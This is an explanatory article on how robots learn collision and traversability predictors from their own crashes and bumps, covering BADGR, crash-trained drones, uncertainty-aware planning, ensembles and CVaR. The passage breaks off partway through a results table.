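# Learned collision and traversability predictors in self-supervised robot navigation

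## How a robot learns from its own bumps, stalls and crashes

In self-supervised robot navigation, a robot learns from recordings of its own driving which ground it can cross and which movements end in a crash. When the robot's sensors register a jolt, a stall or a collision, software uses that reading to label camera images from the moments before, so nobody has to label the training data by hand. A neural network trained on many such examples predicts these events, and a planner uses the predictions to choose the robot's path. Since 2017, researchers have tried the approach on drones, small cars, wheeled and legged robots, and off-road vehicles.

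### Why shape is not enough

Engineers have mostly treated navigation as a problem of geometry. The robot measures the shapes around it, often with lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), builds a map and plans a path through the gaps. This works well in a corridor or on a street, but off the road, shape can be misleading. Tall grass reflects laser light much as a wall does, so the robot stops in front of something it could have pushed through. *BADGR* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) describes a small wheeled robot that learned from experience to drive through some tall grass. Mud causes the opposite error, because it lies flat like a floor and the robot may drive in and sink. *EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) calls such grass a geometric non-hazard and mud a non-geometric hazard. Shape can also be a poor guide to roughness. *BADGR* points out that tall grass has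 a bumpier shape than gravel but gives a smoother ride.

People could instead label patches of an image as grass or mud, then decide how strongly the robot should avoid each. That takes a lot of work, and the right answer depends on the robot, because traversability means how safely and easily a particular robot can cross a piece of ground. *FLINT* (Bonilla, Boisvert et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that can crush brush and a smaller one that cannot. The same photograph needs a different label for each, and a robot's own driving record supplies the label that fits its body.

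### From a drive to a trained predictor

BADGR shows the whole loop in one system. Its 17 kg robot collected data by driving at random. Independent random commands tend to cancel out and leave the robot going mostly straight, so Kahn and colleagues made each command resemble the one before it. This produced long curves and turns like those the robot would need later. As it drove, the robot stored camera images, its commanded speeds and turns, and readings from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a sensor of acceleration and rotation that registers bumps and sudden stops. After a collision, a simple routine backed the robot up and turned it before it drove on. Occasionally the robot flipped over and a person had to set it upright.

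The software searched for events afterwards, on a desktop computer, with the recording thinned to four samples a second. Off-road, it recorded a collision wherever the IMU's acceleration and rotation readings suddenly dropped, and a bump wherever rotation passed a threshold. In built-up areas the team wanted to avoid damaging property, so the software recorded a collision whenever the lidar measured an obstacle close by. The lidar rule also counted grass as an obstacle, so a predictor trained on off-road labels made this way would have learned the mistake that the project set out to remove.

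Each label is then paired with an image from before the event, because an image from the moment of impact comes too late to help. Suppose the IMU registers a crash into a tree. The image from two seconds earlier shows the tree some way ahead, and at four samples a second there are eight commands between that image and the crash. The image and the eight commands become the input of a training example, and "collision at step eight" becomes the correct output. This label is called self-supervised because it is computed from the robot's own sensors, with no person marking the data. Uneventful stretches of the drive yield examples in the same way, and training also requires these because they show which commands did not end in a crash.

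Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. BADGR used cross-entropy, a measure of error that is especially large for confident wrong answers, for yes-or-no events such as collisions, and the squared difference for continuous quantities such as position. A user then writes a reward function, a formula that scores predicted outcomes higher for progress towards the goal and lower for collisions and bumps. A planner searches for the commands with the best score, and the robot carries them out. These drives produce more recordings, which can be labelled and used for further training.

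### Two kinds of predictor

BADGR's network is a collision predictor, a learned model that estimates the chance that a planned action or path ends in a collision. It takes the current image and a sequence of future commands. The first layers condense the image into a set of numbers, which become the starting state of a recurrent network. The recurrent network processes the commands one at a time, and after each one it predicts several things, including whether the robot will have collided and where it will be. The predictions depend on the commands as well as the image, so for a single image the network might predict a 5% chance of collision for a gentle left turn and 90% for driving straight on.

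The other kind of predictor produces a cost map without taking commands as input. The map is a grid of the ground around the robot in which each cell holds a predicted difficulty or danger, and the planner adds up the cells along each candidate path. FLINT is a recent example. Its network divides a camera image into 32 by 32 patches, scores each one, projects the scores onto the ground and passes the grid to a standard planner. One pass takes 68 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the planner can use the resulting grid to score any number of paths.

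Labels for a cost map come from ground that a vehicle has covered. In each image from recorded off-road drives, Bonilla and colleagues marked the strip that the wheels covered in the next two seconds as crossable. One network learned from this strip alone. For another, a segmentation program, which outlines the separate objects and surfaces in an image, spread the label from the strip to the whole surface on which it lay, so that a pass along one side of a trail marked the entire trail. On a route of about 1.1 km, with the same planner, the strip-only network needed eight human interventions, the network with spread labels needed three, and a network trained on human annotations needed seven. Each network had only one run, all on the same day, so the difference between three and seven could be luck. The evidence against strip-only labels looks stronger, because that network also did far worse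 on a separate set of hand-labelled images, scoring 0.639 against 0.956 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A cost map usually gives one value per place, whatever the speed. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation*, object that the same ground can be safe at one speed and unsafe at another. A vehicle that creeps into a ditch may get stuck at the bottom, while a faster one jumps it, and on ruts the slow vehicle is the safe one. Their answer is to store a curve in each cell:

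cost(v) = A · exp(−(v − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here v is the speed, A is the highest cost, μ is the speed at which it occurs, and σ determines how gradually the cost falls as v moves away from μ. For a ditch with A = 0.9, μ = 2 m/s and σ = 1 m/s, the cost is 0.9 at 2 m/s and only about 0.12 at 4 m/s. To obtain the labels, the team drove the same ground several times at different speeds, scored each pass mainly by how far the vehicle rolled or pitched beyond what the slope alone would cause, and fitted the curve to the scores. They report that the vehicle detoured 75% less than with conventional maps. The curve also gives costs for speeds that nobody drove, assuming that danger peaks at only one speed.

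A predictor that takes commands as input can account for speed directly, but the network has to run again for every candidate command. Zhao and colleagues say this is why HDIF, an earlier terrain network with speed as an input, planned at one fixed speed in practice. EVORA's network works patch by patch, but it predicts traction rather than a cost. Traction is the ratio of the robot's actual speed to its commanded speed, so on ground with a traction of 0.5, a command of 2 m/s moves the robot at 1 m/s. The planner uses the predicted traction to work out where the robot will be at each step and how long it will take to reach the goal.

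### What the labels cannot contain

Kahn and colleagues explicitly assume that their robot can learn only about events it has experienced and can measure with its onboard sensors, and that it is acceptable for the robot to experience those events, including crashes.

The sensors miss a lot. BADGR's labels covered collisions, bumps and position, so a drive in which water seeped into the electronics would have been labeled as smooth. The sensors also don't record near misses, because a wheel that passes a few inches from a drop produces the same IMU readings as a wheel in an open field.

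Ground that the robot never crossed has no label. Zhao and colleagues compute the training error only over the labelled pixels, so the network's predictions for other ground are based on its resemblance to those pixels. When Bonilla and colleagues spread labels by segmentation, they mostly avoid marking undriven ground as dangerous, because missing a patch of grass on one drive doesn't show that grass is unsafe. Their strip-only network, however, was trained on undriven patches as negative examples. They attribute its poor results to the narrowness of the strip, but the negative examples may also have contributed.

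A small robot can collect training data by bumping into bushes, but some accidents, such as driving off a cliff, are too destructive to stage. Cai and colleagues name collisions and falls from cliff edges as cases of this kind and warn that they can leave a large gap between the training data and the world. The gap covers the situations where a missed hazard, a real danger that the predictor scores as safe, would do the most damage.

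Labels also depend on the abilities of the vehicle that produced them, so they may be wrong for a different vehicle. This was a risk in FLINT's trial, which used labels from recordings of an all-terrain vehicle to guide a Clearpath Husky.

### How a planner uses the predictions

Many of these systems use a sampling planner, which scores many candidate action sequences with the predictor, executes the start of the best sequence or of a weighted average, and plans again. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (Honda, 2025), a tutorial and survey, begins with the simplest version, random shooting, which draws many random command sequences, predicts the cost of each, and picks the one with the lowest cost. This wastes most of the samples, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of quantities to choose.

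Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a common sampling planner, averages the candidates by score. It draws random variations on its previous plan and predicts where each would lead and what it would cost. The new plan is the average of all the candidates, in which candidate k has the weight

wₖ = exp(−Jₖ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−Jⱼ/λ)

where Jₖ is its cost and λ, the temperature, sets how strongly cheap candidates dominate. With three candidates of cost 1, 2 and 5 and a temperature of 1, the weights come to about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. At a temperature of 0.2 the cheapest takes over 99% and the planner behaves almost like random shooting. The robot carries out only the first command of the new plan. Then it takes a fresh sensor reading and the procedure starts over, with the rest of the plan as its starting point.

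Averaging the candidates can itself cause a crash. If the best candidates pass a tree 20 degrees to the left and 20 degrees to the right and score equally well, their average goes straight into the trunk. Honda says random fluctuations often shift the average to one side as the robot gets closer, but he lists steering into the obstacle as a real failure, and much of the research he surveys is aimed at preventing it.

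Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, showed that the method was fast enough for hard driving. Their planner ran 40 times a second on a graphics processor and drove a one-fifth-scale vehicle around a dirt track for more than 100 km. The method needs no derivatives, so it can use any function that returns a score, which makes it easy to combine with neural networks. *Learning Terrain-Aware Kinodynamic Model for Autonomous Off-Road Rally Driving* (2023) runs each candidate command sequence step by step through a learned model of the vehicle before taking the same weighted average, and adds smoothing to stop the commands from chattering.

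In simulation, Cai and colleagues used 1,024 candidates of 100 steps each, with a tenth of a second per step. The planner therefore looked ten seconds ahead and used 102,400 predicted positions for each new plan. Even a predictor that is seldom wrong will be wrong about some of these, and a search for the best score favours candidates whose errors make bad ground look good.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

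Predictions can be unreliable for different reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing training data, so more data could reduce it. For example, a network trained only on dry grass and gravel has no data about ice, and a few hours of driving on ice would help. Ice is out-of-distribution (OOD) for this network, meaning unlike its training data. The network will still return a number for ice, but you can't tell from the number alone that no training data support it.

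Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data the robot collects. Two clumps of bushes may look identical to the camera, although one bends under the wheels and the other hides a stem that stops them. Cai and colleagues found quite different traction in vegetation that looked similar. If half of such clumps give a traction of 0.8 and half give 0, the average is 0.4, which none of them gives. Their network therefore predicts a distribution of traction values for each patch. On familiar but variable ground, their planner weighs the risk of getting stuck against the time saved, and it avoids ground that is unlike the training data.

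The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models separately and measure how much they disagree. This method, called an ensemble, goes back to *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024), in which a small off-road car learned to drive fast with fewer crashes, explains why it should work. Training pushes the models to agree only on the data they share, so on other inputs their different starting points lead to different answers.

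*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification, describes how an ensemble can also separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose six members estimate the chance of a collision. If all six return 50%, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because every member predicts that a collision is as likely as not. If three return 0% and three return 100%, the average is still 50%, but the uncertainty is epistemic, because the members' predictions conflict.

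Recent work suggests that disagreement may be a poor guide to error far from the training data, where a robot most needs a warning. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five separately trained copies of a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action. Near the training data, disagreement ranked the models' errors fairly well, with a correlation of 0.678, but away from the data the correlation fell to 0.027. How far these figures apply to terrain predictors is an open question. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Where the data don't determine a network's output, the spread between members reflects their random starting values, and a training setting fixes the size of that spread. In a case with an exact solution, doubling the setting quadruples the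 variance between members, although the data and the true uncertainty are unchanged.

### Planning for the bad outcomes

Several of these systems plan with the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the predicted distribution, which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. For example, a patch of ground might have ten equally likely traction values: 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. Their mean is 0.68. The CVaR for the worst fifth is the mean of the lowest two values, 0.2. If the robot is commanded to drive at 2 m/s, its predicted speed across the patch is 1.36 m/s using the mean but only 0.4 m/s using the CVaR. With the CVaR, a longer route around the patch may therefore have a shorter predicted travel time. Stachowicz and Levine prefer CVaR to the single worst outcome because the worst outcome can be extremely noisy and, in some systems, has no limit.

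A parameter α sets the fraction, but papers define it in opposite ways. A lower α is more cautious in EVORA, where α is the share of outcomes included in the average, but less cautious in RACER, where it is in effect the share left out. RACER's written definition is ambiguous, but its algorithm averages over the worst 1 − α of outcomes, and its results become more conservative as α approaches 1.

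| Outcomes in the average | α in EVORA | α in RACER |
|---|---|---|
| All (the plain mean) | 1 | 0 |
| Worst 40% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Worst 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Worst 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

CVaR also gives weight to a danger that only one member of an ensemble predicts. Stachowicz and Levine show a simulated drive that ends in a rollover. Shortly beforehand, only one member predicted the danger, and the CVaR dropped sharply while the average prediction stayed high. If an ordinary drive has a value of 10 and a rollover 0, and four of five members give a rollover no chance while the fifth gives it 50%, the pooled chance of a rollover is 10%. The mean value is then 9, but the CVaR, taken here as the average over the worst tenth of outcomes, is 0. If the fifth member had also given a rollover no chance, because none of the training drives contained one, the CVaR would have been 10.

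## Drones and a small car that learned by crashing, 2017

A collision predictor needs crashes in its training data, and crashes damage robots. Two research groups took opposite approaches to this problem. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) at Carnegie Mellon University flew a cheap drone into obstacles as often as they could. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to keep crashes slow and let the robot speed up only where its predictor's uncertainty had become low.

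### A drone built to crash

Gandhi and colleagues used the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a hobby drone with a camera, an accelerometer and a protective hull that was cheap to replace. Their software picked a random direction, flew the drone in a straight line until it hit something, then returned it to its starting point and repeated the process. The drone's motion sensors were too inaccurate for the return trip, so the team attached a second camera to help track its position. They recorded 11,500 crashes in 20 indoor environments over 40 hours of flying.

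The team flew the drone at random rather than having a person steer it into things, because they expected human intuition to bias the data. Other researchers had trained drones to copy human pilots, but pilots rarely hit anything they can avoid, so their recordings held few examples of what not to do. Once a network had learned from the random flights, the team let it fly the drone and recorded the crashes that still happened. These were especially useful for further training because each one showed a situation the network had got wrong.

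To label the images, the software found the moment of impact in the accelerometer readings and cut the recording there. It marked a set number of images from the start of the flight as safe and a set number from just before the impact as unsafe, and it ignored those in between. This avoided having to define exactly how close to a wall was dangerous. However, the labels depended on time rather than measured distance, so if a flight began near a wall, images taken there could still be labeled safe.

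Gandhi and colleagues took AlexNet, an image-recognition network already trained on a large collection of photographs, and trained it further to estimate the probability that flying straight ahead was safe. Unlike BADGR's predictor, it did not take commands as input, so it could not directly compare a left turn with a right turn. Instead, the team ran it on the whole image and on crops from the left and right sides. A high score for the left crop meant that the drone could probably fly left.

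The drone steered using the three scores. If the score for the whole image was above a threshold, the drone flew forward at a fixed speed and turned at a rate proportional to the right score minus the left score. Otherwise it stopped and rotated towards the side with the higher score until the whole-image score passed the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.6 and scores of 0.3 for the left, 0.8 for the whole image and 0.7 for the right, the drone would fly forward while turning right at a rate proportional to 0.4. If the whole-image score then dropped to 0.2 with the other two unchanged, the drone would stop and keep turning right until that score rose above 0.6.

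### How far the drone flew

The team compared this method with three others, flying each one five times in each of six indoor environments. The simplest alternative flew straight in whichever direction turned out best. The second steered using a network trained on about 220,000 indoor examples to estimate depth from a single image. The third was a person with a joystick who could see only the drone's camera image. A flight ended when the drone collided with something or began to circle on the spot. The table gives the average distance flown in metres.

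| Environment | Straight line | Depth network | Crash-trained network | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass doors | 3.3 | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor (in training data) | 6.2 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
| Building entrance (in training data) | 2.7 | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Narrow hallway | 6.2 | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Same hallway with chairs | 2.7 | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |
| Wean Hall, with right-angle turns | 4.2 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |

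The drone flew about two to nine times as far with the crash-trained network as with the depth network. The crash-trained network also beat the human pilots in the hallway, with and without chairs, where some gaps were less than a metre wide. Both hallway settings were new to the network, so it had not just memorised its training buildings. The drone flew slowly, averaging about half a metre per second.

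The depth network had particular trouble with glass, where it placed the nearest obstacle too far away, and with plain walls, which offered few visual cues to depth. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that their own network had learned visual signs of glass from crashing into windows, but they did not test this directly. Their network still struggled with glass, covering only a third of the distance that human pilots did in the corridor with glass doors. It did about as badly relative to the pilots in Wean Hall.

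### Getting labels without the crashes

These results did not show whether the crashes were necessary. In the IEEE Spectrum article *Drone Uses AI and 11,500 Crashes to Learn How to Fly*, Ackerman wrote that he was unsure whether a drone learned more by crashing than it would without crashing. He saw convenience as the advantage, since the drone could collect and label its own data while people did little more than change batteries and hulls.

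In 2018 Kouris and Bouganis instead used distance sensors, which let a drone measure how far away an obstacle is without hitting it. Their dataset, which Imperial College London published, gives the measured distance to a collision in three directions for each image. According to the survey *Deep Learning and Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), their network kept a drone flying without a collision 1.7 times as long as Gandhi and colleagues' method did. A distance carries more information than a label of "near" or "far", which may explain part of the gain.

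Crashes can also provide more than a yes-or-no label. Raistrick, Kulkarni and Fouhey (2021), in *Collision Replay*, had a simulated robot wander through buildings and labelled each earlier position with the number of steps left until the next bump. A single count can overstate the distance to a wall, because a wandering robot rarely takes the shortest route. They calculate that a robot that starts 20 steps from a wall, moving towards it 80% of the time and away from it otherwise, takes 33 steps on average to reach it, but about one such walk in eight takes 24 steps or fewer. Their network therefore predicts a probability for each number of steps, and they use the smallest plausible number to estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle.

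*DroNet* (2018) used recordings from cars and bicycles to train a drone to fly in city streets, because collecting the data with a drone would have endangered pedestrians and other vehicles.

### Learning from slow crashes

A replaceable hull doesn't help a heavy or fast robot. The Berkeley group, which included the researchers who later built BADGR, proposed that a robot should move slowly wherever its collision predictor is uncertain. Low-speed crashes would do little damage and supply the missing data. As the predictor improved, the robot could move faster.

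Like BADGR's later network, the predictor took a camera image and planned commands, but it gave a single collision probability for the whole sequence. It was tiny by current standards, with two layers of 40 units each. The team shrank the drone's images to 16 by 16 grey pixels and the car's to 32 by 18. The planner picked the best-scoring sequence from a fixed set that covered various directions and speeds, with 190 sequences for the drone and 49 for the car. After each round of driving or flying, the team added the new recordings to the data and retrained the predictor.

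To estimate how far the predictions could be trusted, Kahn and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks by bootstrapping. Each network gets its own dataset, drawn at random with replacement from the full one and equal to it in size. Some examples appear several times and, in a large dataset, about 37% don't appear at all. These differences between the datasets should make the networks disagree most about rare situations.

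The team combined bootstrapping with dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units each time the network runs. Engineers normally use dropout only during training, to stop a network from relying too heavily on particular units. If it stays on afterwards, running the same network several times on the same image gives a range of answers. This takes much less computation than training more networks, but Kahn and colleagues note that dropout tends to understate uncertainty. With bootstrapping, a robot can run only a few networks in real time, and such a small ensemble often gives a poor estimate of uncertainty. In simulation the team used 50 networks and switched off 20% of the units. On the real robots they were limited to five networks and switched off 5%.

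### Turning disagreement into caution

Each run of a network produces a raw score, y, which can be any positive or negative number. The logistic function L converts it into a probability:

L(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−y))

A score of 0 becomes 50%, and large negative scores become probabilities close to zero. The planner takes the mean m and the standard deviation s of all the scores for a candidate sequence, and calculates a cautious estimate of the collision probability:

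risk = L(m + λs)

The user chooses λ, the weight given to disagreement. Suppose the mean score is −3, which alone gives a collision probability of about 0.05. If the standard deviation is 2 and λ is 2, the adjusted score is −3 + 4 = 1 and the risk rises to 0.73. If the standard deviation is only 0.2, the adjusted score is −2.6 and the risk is 0.07.

Kahn and colleagues used the spread of the raw scores rather than the spread of the probabilities because the logistic function is almost flat near 0 and 1 and would hide disagreement between the networks. Suppose two networks return raw scores of −10 and −4. As probabilities, these are about 0.00005 and 0.018, so the networks appear to agree that a collision is very unlikely. But the raw scores have a mean of −7 and a standard deviation of 3, which gives a risk of 0.27 when λ = 2.

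The planner then adds the cost of a possible collision to the cost of falling short of the task:

total cost = task cost + risk · c · v²

Here v is the robot's speed and c is a weight that the user sets. Halving the speed cuts the collision cost to a quarter, so the planner can respond to a high risk by slowing down as well as by steering away.

A simplified example shows how strongly disagreement between the networks affects speed. Suppose the target speed is 1.6 m/s, the task cost is (v − 1.6)², c is 10, and the risk is the same at every speed. The speed that minimizes the total cost is then v = 1.6 / (1 + 10 · risk). When the networks disagree and the risk is 0.73, this speed is about 0.19 m/s. When they agree and the risk is 0.07, it is about 0.95 m/s, not far below the 1.1 m/s that the planner would choose if it ignored disagreement.

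The low risk is appropriate if the networks agree because they have seen many similar situations, but they can also agree on a mistake. If the training data contain no glass walls and every network scores a glass wall as an open corridor, the standard deviation stays small and the robot drives toward the glass at almost full speed.

### Separating uncertainty from mere slowness

Kahn and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated drone that had to fly forward at 0.5 m/s past a single cylinder with a radius of 20 cm. Each experiment had 20 training rounds of 20 flights each, and they repeated it with five random seeds. With λ = 0, the drone came close to its target speed by the end but crashed at high speed along the way. Higher values of λ led to fewer and slower crashes but also slowed learning, and with the highest values the drone never reached the best performance.

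Any rule that makes a drone fly more slowly will reduce fast crashes, so these results alone don't show that the uncertainty estimates were useful. To check, the team replaced the uncertainty term in the formula with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and made the drone worse at its task. A constant of 100 made training much safer but sharply reduced performance. A constant adds the same amount to every candidate's score, so it cannot single out the unfamiliar ones. If it is large enough, it pushes every risk close to 1 and the planner avoids speed everywhere. Raising the weight c while ignoring uncertainty did not reduce collisions.

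This is good evidence that disagreement between the networks carried useful information about the drone's surroundings, at least in a world with one obstacle. The team ran this control only in simulation, with ten times as many networks as the real robots could use.

### Trials with a real drone and a car

The real drone, a Parrot Bebop 2, had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 m/s. Each experiment started from the same six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes, and then ran five rounds of training. In the example the paper illustrates, the drone flew slowly and hit nothing in the first round, flew faster and collided in the second, and passed the obstacle at high speed in the third.

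To protect the drone, a pilot took over whenever a crash seemed imminent, and the software recorded this as a collision, so these labels reflected a person's judgement rather than an impact measured by a sensor. The team ran five experiments with λ = 0 and five with λ = 2. When uncertainty was taken into account (λ = 2), the drone crashed substantially less, especially at higher speeds, but it took longer to approach the target speed and its final performance was worse. Without a constant-penalty control on the real drone, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from flying more slowly.

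The car was a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled model with front switches that registered collisions. It was allowed to crash at full speed and started without human demonstrations. It had to drive at 1.2 m/s past an obstacle and between side walls. Each experiment had ten rounds of training and about 15 minutes of driving in total, because every run ended after a collision or five seconds.

With λ = 1, the car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s during training than with λ = 0. Both versions finished almost 70% of their final runs without a collision and reached similar speeds, so caution did little to reduce the car's final performance. The evidence that it helped is weak, because the team ran only two experiments for each setting and a 13% difference could easily be chance.

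Kahn and colleagues warn that the method depends heavily on the accuracy of its uncertainty estimates. The robot may crash at high speed if the estimates are too optimistic, and it will stay slow and never learn to do the task well if they are too pessimistic. They suggest that the real drone's final performance may have been disappointing because its estimates were too pessimistic, or because the planner got stuck with a poor strategy when nothing in the method encouraged it to try alternatives.

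### What later robots kept and dropped

The Berkeley group soon dropped the uncertainty estimate and the choice of speed. In *Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Computation Graphs for Robot Navigation*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) trained another one-tenth-scale car at a constant 1.2 m/s. The car detected its own crashes, backed up and drove on, and a person had to step in only when it flipped over, about every 30 minutes. The predictor still took planned commands as input, but it now gave a separate collision probability for each step, so it also learned from the labels when a crash would happen.

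After training on four hours of data, the car drove an average of 52.4 m through a university building before crashing, compared with 3.4 m for random driving. Its median run was 29.3 m and its longest was 197 m. The small car could evidently survive crashes at this speed, so there was much less reason to drive slowly. BADGR kept the step-by-step predictions and also left out the uncertainty estimate. Speed limits that loosen with experience did not return until RACER in 2024.

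In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) kept the uncertainty estimate but dropped its link to speed. They used five bootstrapped networks, each run 20 times with dropout, to train a simulated vehicle to avoid moving pedestrians. They argue that slowing down or stopping is not always safe, for example on a highway, so their planner penalises uncertain actions regardless of speed. To avoid getting stuck, the planner favours uncertain actions early in training so that the vehicle tries new things, then gradually shifts to penalising them. When the penalty was constant instead, 80% of runs in a difficult test ended in a collision.

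The networks' predictions differed more when Lütjens and colleagues added noise to the vehicle's observations or removed part of them, and in three of four such tests the vehicle had fewer collisions than one that ignored uncertainty. But when they trained the vehicle among cooperative pedestrians and tested it among uncooperative ones, the uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that the new behaviour may have resembled the training data, since cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when they are far away, or that dropout underestimated the uncertainty. Their method also measured the spread of the probabilities rather than of the raw scores, which Kahn and colleagues had warned could hide differences between the networks' predictions.

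*Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction* (Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues, 2022) describes ORACLE, a drone planner whose training crashes all took place in a simulator, which supplied about 1.5 million examples. ORACLE still added a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean, but estimated the predictor's uncertainty with dropout alone. It also accounted for errors in the drone's measured speed and rotation. Nguyen and colleagues object that when a planner combines progress and collision risk into one score, as the Berkeley cost does, a large gain in progress can outweigh the danger. ORACLE first discards every candidate whose risk is too far above that of the safest one, then picks the remaining candidate that points closest to the goal. Because the limit is relative, it still chooses a candidate when all of them are dangerous.

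In a simulated test with familiar obstacles and accurate measurements, ORACLE and a version of it that ignored uncertainty each flew 20 times without a collision. With unfamiliar obstacles and large measurement errors, ORACLE crashed in 10 of 20 flights and the other version crashed in all 20. The test changed both conditions at once, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from recognising unfamiliar obstacles. ORACLE's 50% crash rate is also far too high for a drone that relies on it alone.

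Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues (2025) built on ORACLE in *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests*. They averaged the predictions of three networks that learned from simulated crashes. This predictor occasionally produced unsafe commands, especially in unfamiliar or very cluttered places, so they added a geometric supervisor, a program that detects nearby obstacles in the depth image and blocks any command that would steer the drone towards them.

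In a dense spruce forest near Helsinki, the new system completed all 15 of its 60 m flights at 1 m/s and all 15 at 1.3 m/s, while an earlier version of ORACLE completed 5 of 15 at 1 m/s. The team had also improved the depth images, position tracking and steering, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the supervisor. In a forest with more thin branches, the system completed 12 of 15 flights. Del Col and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the stereo camera, which sometimes misses thin branches, causing the predictor to underestimate the risk of collision. The supervisor uses the same depth image, so it cannot block a flight into a branch that the camera has missed.

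## BADGR: failure in a new area, and success after three more hours of data

The Berkeley group's 2017 car learned to drive inside a university building. With BADGR, Kahn and colleagues took the same kind of collision predictor outdoors, where the ground varies as well as the obstacles. The robot drove well at the sites where it had collected its data. In one new area it crashed on every trial, but after training on three more hours of data from that area, it reached its goal on every trial. The experiment was small, but the team changed only the training data, so the result is clear evidence that the first model lacked data from the new area.

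### Forty-two hours of random driving

BADGR ran on a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot about half a metre long, and steered by camera images and GPS. The robot also carried a single-plane lidar, which the team used to label data and to guide a rival system in the tests. It drove at random for 34 hours in urban terrain and 8 hours off-road, while people watched over a video link and could take over if needed.

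Random driving suits this kind of predictor because BADGR's network learns what happens after a given image and series of commands, and that relationship is the same however the commands were chosen. Some reinforcement learning methods, which learn by trial and error, can use only recordings made by the latest version of the robot's driving policy, so they have to discard older ones after each update. BADGR's old recordings stay useful and the team can add new ones at any time, which the experiment in the new area depended on.

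### What the labels could not distinguish

For each label, a person wrote a short piece of code that turns raw sensor readings into an event. Kahn and colleagues still call the labels self-supervised, because the same code can label any amount of data without further work. The code also limits what the robot can learn. The last column of the table below lists dangers that each rule would probably miss or confuse. The team reported the rollover, but the other dangers are inferences from the rules.

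| Label | Rule | Danger missed or confused |
|---|---|---|
| Collision in urban areas | The lidar measures an obstacle close by | A kerb or downward step below the plane that the lidar scans |
| Collision off-road | Acceleration and rotation readings suddenly drop | Sinking gradually into mud |
| Bump | The speed of rotation passes a threshold | A rollover, which gets the same label as a rough lawn |

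When the robot flips over, its rotation passes the threshold and the code records a bump. Off-road, the code may also record a collision, because the readings drop suddenly when the robot comes to rest. The robot would get the same labels from driving over rough ground into a bush. The network had no separate output for a rollover, so the planner could not treat a rollover as worse than a collision the robot could back away from.

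Another rule could have fixed this, because an IMU also senses the direction of gravity. Traffic is a harder problem because a street is smooth and open, so these rules would mark driving down the middle of it as safe until a car came close.

### How the score puts collisions first

For an image and a series of H planned commands, the predictor returns three results for each step:

f(image, a₁, …, a_H) → (p₁, b₁, x₁), …, (p_H, b_H, x_H)

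Here p is the probability that the robot will have collided, b is the probability of a bump, and x is the robot's position. The planner converts these into a cost for each step and looks for the commands with the lowest total. (Kahn and colleagues write it as a reward, which is the same quantity with a minus sign.) The cost of one step is

cost = p + w₁ · [(1 − p) · θ/π + p] + w₂ · [(1 − p) · b + p]

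where θ is the angle between the direction of the predicted position and the direction of the goal. The user sets the weights w₁, for heading towards the goal, and w₂, for avoiding bumps. If a collision is certain, p is 1 and both brackets equal 1. The step then gets the highest possible cost, however smooth the path is and however directly it leads to the goal.

Suppose both weights are 0.5, which makes the highest possible cost 2. A detour that points 45 degrees away from the goal, with a 5% chance of a collision and a 10% chance of a bump, costs about 0.27 per step. A smooth path straight towards the goal but into a tree costs 1.8 if the predicted chance of a collision is 90%. If the predicted chance is only 5%, the same path costs 0.1 and the planner chooses it over the detour, so putting collisions first protects the robot only from collisions that the network predicts.

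BADGR uses a sampling planner, which builds each candidate one command at a time from its previous plan:

candidateₕ = β · (planₕ₊₁ + noise) + (1 − β) · candidateₕ₋₁

The planner shifts the previous plan by one step because the robot has already carried out its first command. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much each command depends on the one before. For example, if β is 0.5 and the previous plan was to drive straight, a single random turn of size 1 becomes a turn of 0.5, followed by 0.25 and 0.125. The candidates are therefore smooth curves, much like the random driving in the training data. The planner then averages them with weights proportional to exp(γ · reward), which is the MPPI rule with γ in place of 1/λ.

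### Paved paths and tall grass

The first test was in urban terrain, with five runs from each of five starting points. Kahn and colleagues compared BADGR with a system that used lidar to steer around obstacles and with a robot that drove straight toward the goal.

| Method | Goals reached | Average bumpiness |
|---|---|---|
| BADGR | 25 of 25 | 8.7 |
| BADGR without the bump term | 25 of 25 | 15.0 |
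| Lidar | 25 of 25 | 13.3 |
| Driving straight | 5 of 25 | – |

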